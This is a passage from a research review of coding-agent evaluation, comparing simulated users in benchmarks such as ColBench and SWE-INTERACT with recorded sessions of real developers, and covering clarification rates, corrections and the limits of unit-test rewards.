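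*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions between real users and coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, at 63%. Models that passed more often also needed fewer corrections from the simulated user, with a correlation of −0.92 across seven models. A model with access to the code and test results decided whether each attempt passed, because fixed tests can reject valid solutions or miss requirements that the user added later.

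### How real developers behave

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest record of real sessions. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers chose to log their work with coding agents. These sessions differ from ColBench conversations at the start, middle and end.

*SWE-INTERACT* studied thousands of messages from developers' sessions with coding assistants and describes the typical first instruction as brief, incomplete or vague. Written bug reports are often vague too. King and Flanigan cite a review that found 39% of the original SWE-bench issues too vague to tell what a successful solution would look like.

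Agents seldom ask for missing information. In its sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while developers interrupted it or pushed back against its work after about half of their prompts. (Papers that cite the first release of the data, from April, give slightly lower figures.) So developers seem to supply most of the missing information by correcting the agent after it has acted, rather than by answering its questions.

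Some corrections supply a fact the agent lacked, some reject its work, and some report that the code doesn't run. Developers also react to plans. In 14.7% of the cases where they interrupted an agent, its last action was the step that ends planning, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all actions. Showing a plan may therefore bring out objections that a list of questions would miss.

Complete changes of mind are rarer. The researchers sorted sessions into the same three types of user that SWE-DIVE simulates, plus a category for the rest. The most common type keeps a stable goal and corrects the details. Users who changed the goal accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the other sessions. In one session, a developer first wanted to hide a command and later to remove it. Smaller changes of direction may be more common, because they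 count as corrections in this data.

The assumption that the developer's goal stays fixed therefore fits most sessions fairly well. ColBench is less realistic in ending the conversation as soon as the assistant submits its code. A real web-shop owner could try `shipping_cost` with a 60-euro basket, see a charge and point out that shipping is free from 50 euros. The assistant could then correct its wrong guess in one more round of work, whereas in training it would lose the whole all-or-nothing reward.

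Some questions are less valuable when the developer can correct the code later. The owner will probably notice the wrong threshold at once, but if the function sets free shipping for unknown countries, nobody may notice until such an order arrives. An assistant working with real developers should save its questions for mistakes that the developers would miss or find hard to undo. Rewarding only the final test results doesn't train this behavior, because a failed test lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not a person would have spotted the fault.

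Real developers also ask for explanations, which hidden tests can't score. Help with understanding existing code was the most common kind of request that the researchers could identify, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for creating new code.

These sessions don't represent all programmers. The developers were early users of one logging tool, about 16% of the sessions come from its maker's own repository, and sessions whose code the developer abandoned may be missing. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels matched human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback, so "about half" is a rough figure.

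### How closely simulated users match real ones

Wu and colleagues built a simulated user from each recorded session, giving it the original user's goals and the circumstances in which that person had spoken up. When four people compared real and simulated conversations and tried to pick the real one, they chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, a simulated user can look convincing without behaving like the person it replaces.

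Yet in most of the experiments, this simulator conveyed only about 72% to 74% of what the original users had asked for, by the researchers' weighted measure. The people judging the conversations could not easily notice missing requests. In training with hidden tests, these omissions matter more than unnatural phrasing, because the assistant can fail a test for a requirement the simulator never mentioned.

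Natural wording is easier to achieve. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 of their artificially vague requests alongside real questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The artificial requests averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the real questions 4.25. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference. It also covered only the opening request, after which the simulated user follows a fixed script.

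The simulated user's patience and willingness to share information affect results more directly. *SWE-INTERACT* compared a user modelled on the detail-minded developers in the recorded sessions with a neutral one that gave requirements when the agent asked. Four of the five agents solved fewer tasks with the more realistic user. Opus 4.8 fell from 29.3% to 22.7%, and its conversations nearly doubled in length. That is a difference of only five tasks out of 75, so the decline across four agents is better evidence than any single result. The results suggest that scores with a neutral, cooperative user somewhat overstate performance.

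Developers also differ in which questions they can answer. In *Talk2Code*, Yang, Xie and colleagues adapted tasks from ColBench and another dataset for novice, intermediate and expert users. They argue that novices find an assistant's questions too technical, intermediate users find them excessive, and experts find them too shallow. For instance, a novice who wants a simple login page may not know how to answer a question about authentication standards.

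ColBench's simulated developer can answer technical questions by reading the reference solution, so an assistant trained with it can earn a reward even if it asks questions that a novice couldn't answer. For `shipping_cost`, either "Should I use `math.ceil`?" or "Should 1.601 euros become 1.60 or 1.61?" would settle the rounding requirement in training, but many shop owners could answer only the second.

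Few studies directly compare human and simulated answers. In Mu and colleagues' ClarifyGPT experiments, ten human participants helped GPT-4 only slightly more than the simulated user did. But the participants and the simulated user had both read the test cases, which give correct outputs that ordinary developers haven't written down in advance.

*UserSWE* (2026) cites a study whose title calls simulated users "unreliable proxies for human users" in evaluations of agents. Modelling simulators on real human behaviour may partly solve this problem. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Suh and others in which such simulators produced substantially better assistants than simulators that were only instructed to play a role. If this holds for programming, recorded sessions with real developers could improve the simulated developer even where hidden tests remain the only reward.

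### Trials with human developers

None of the studies cited here reports a trial in which human developers used an assistant trained only on a final unit-test reward, though several come close. In CollabLLM's user study, people wrote documents rather than programs. The agent that 33 programmers used in the study by Sun and colleagues was trained to find the right functions, with extra rewards for saving the user effort. CLARITI's questions went to GPT-5 rather than to people. Composer learned from real developers, but its reward came partly from their reactions.

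In a fairly simple first trial, researchers could give developers the requirements of ColBench tasks in plain words and have them work with versions of an assistant from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The hidden tests would still score the code, while the researchers recorded corrections, unanswerable questions and the developers' time. The trial should also include a well-prompted but untrained assistant, given how much prompting alone achieved for King and Flanigan.

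Even that trial would use requirements someone else had written. On their own projects, developers work out some of what they want as they go, and there are no hidden tests to settle who was right. Researchers would need other measures, such as how often developers correct the assistant and how much of its code they keep. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, developers kept 59.4% of the code agents wrote.
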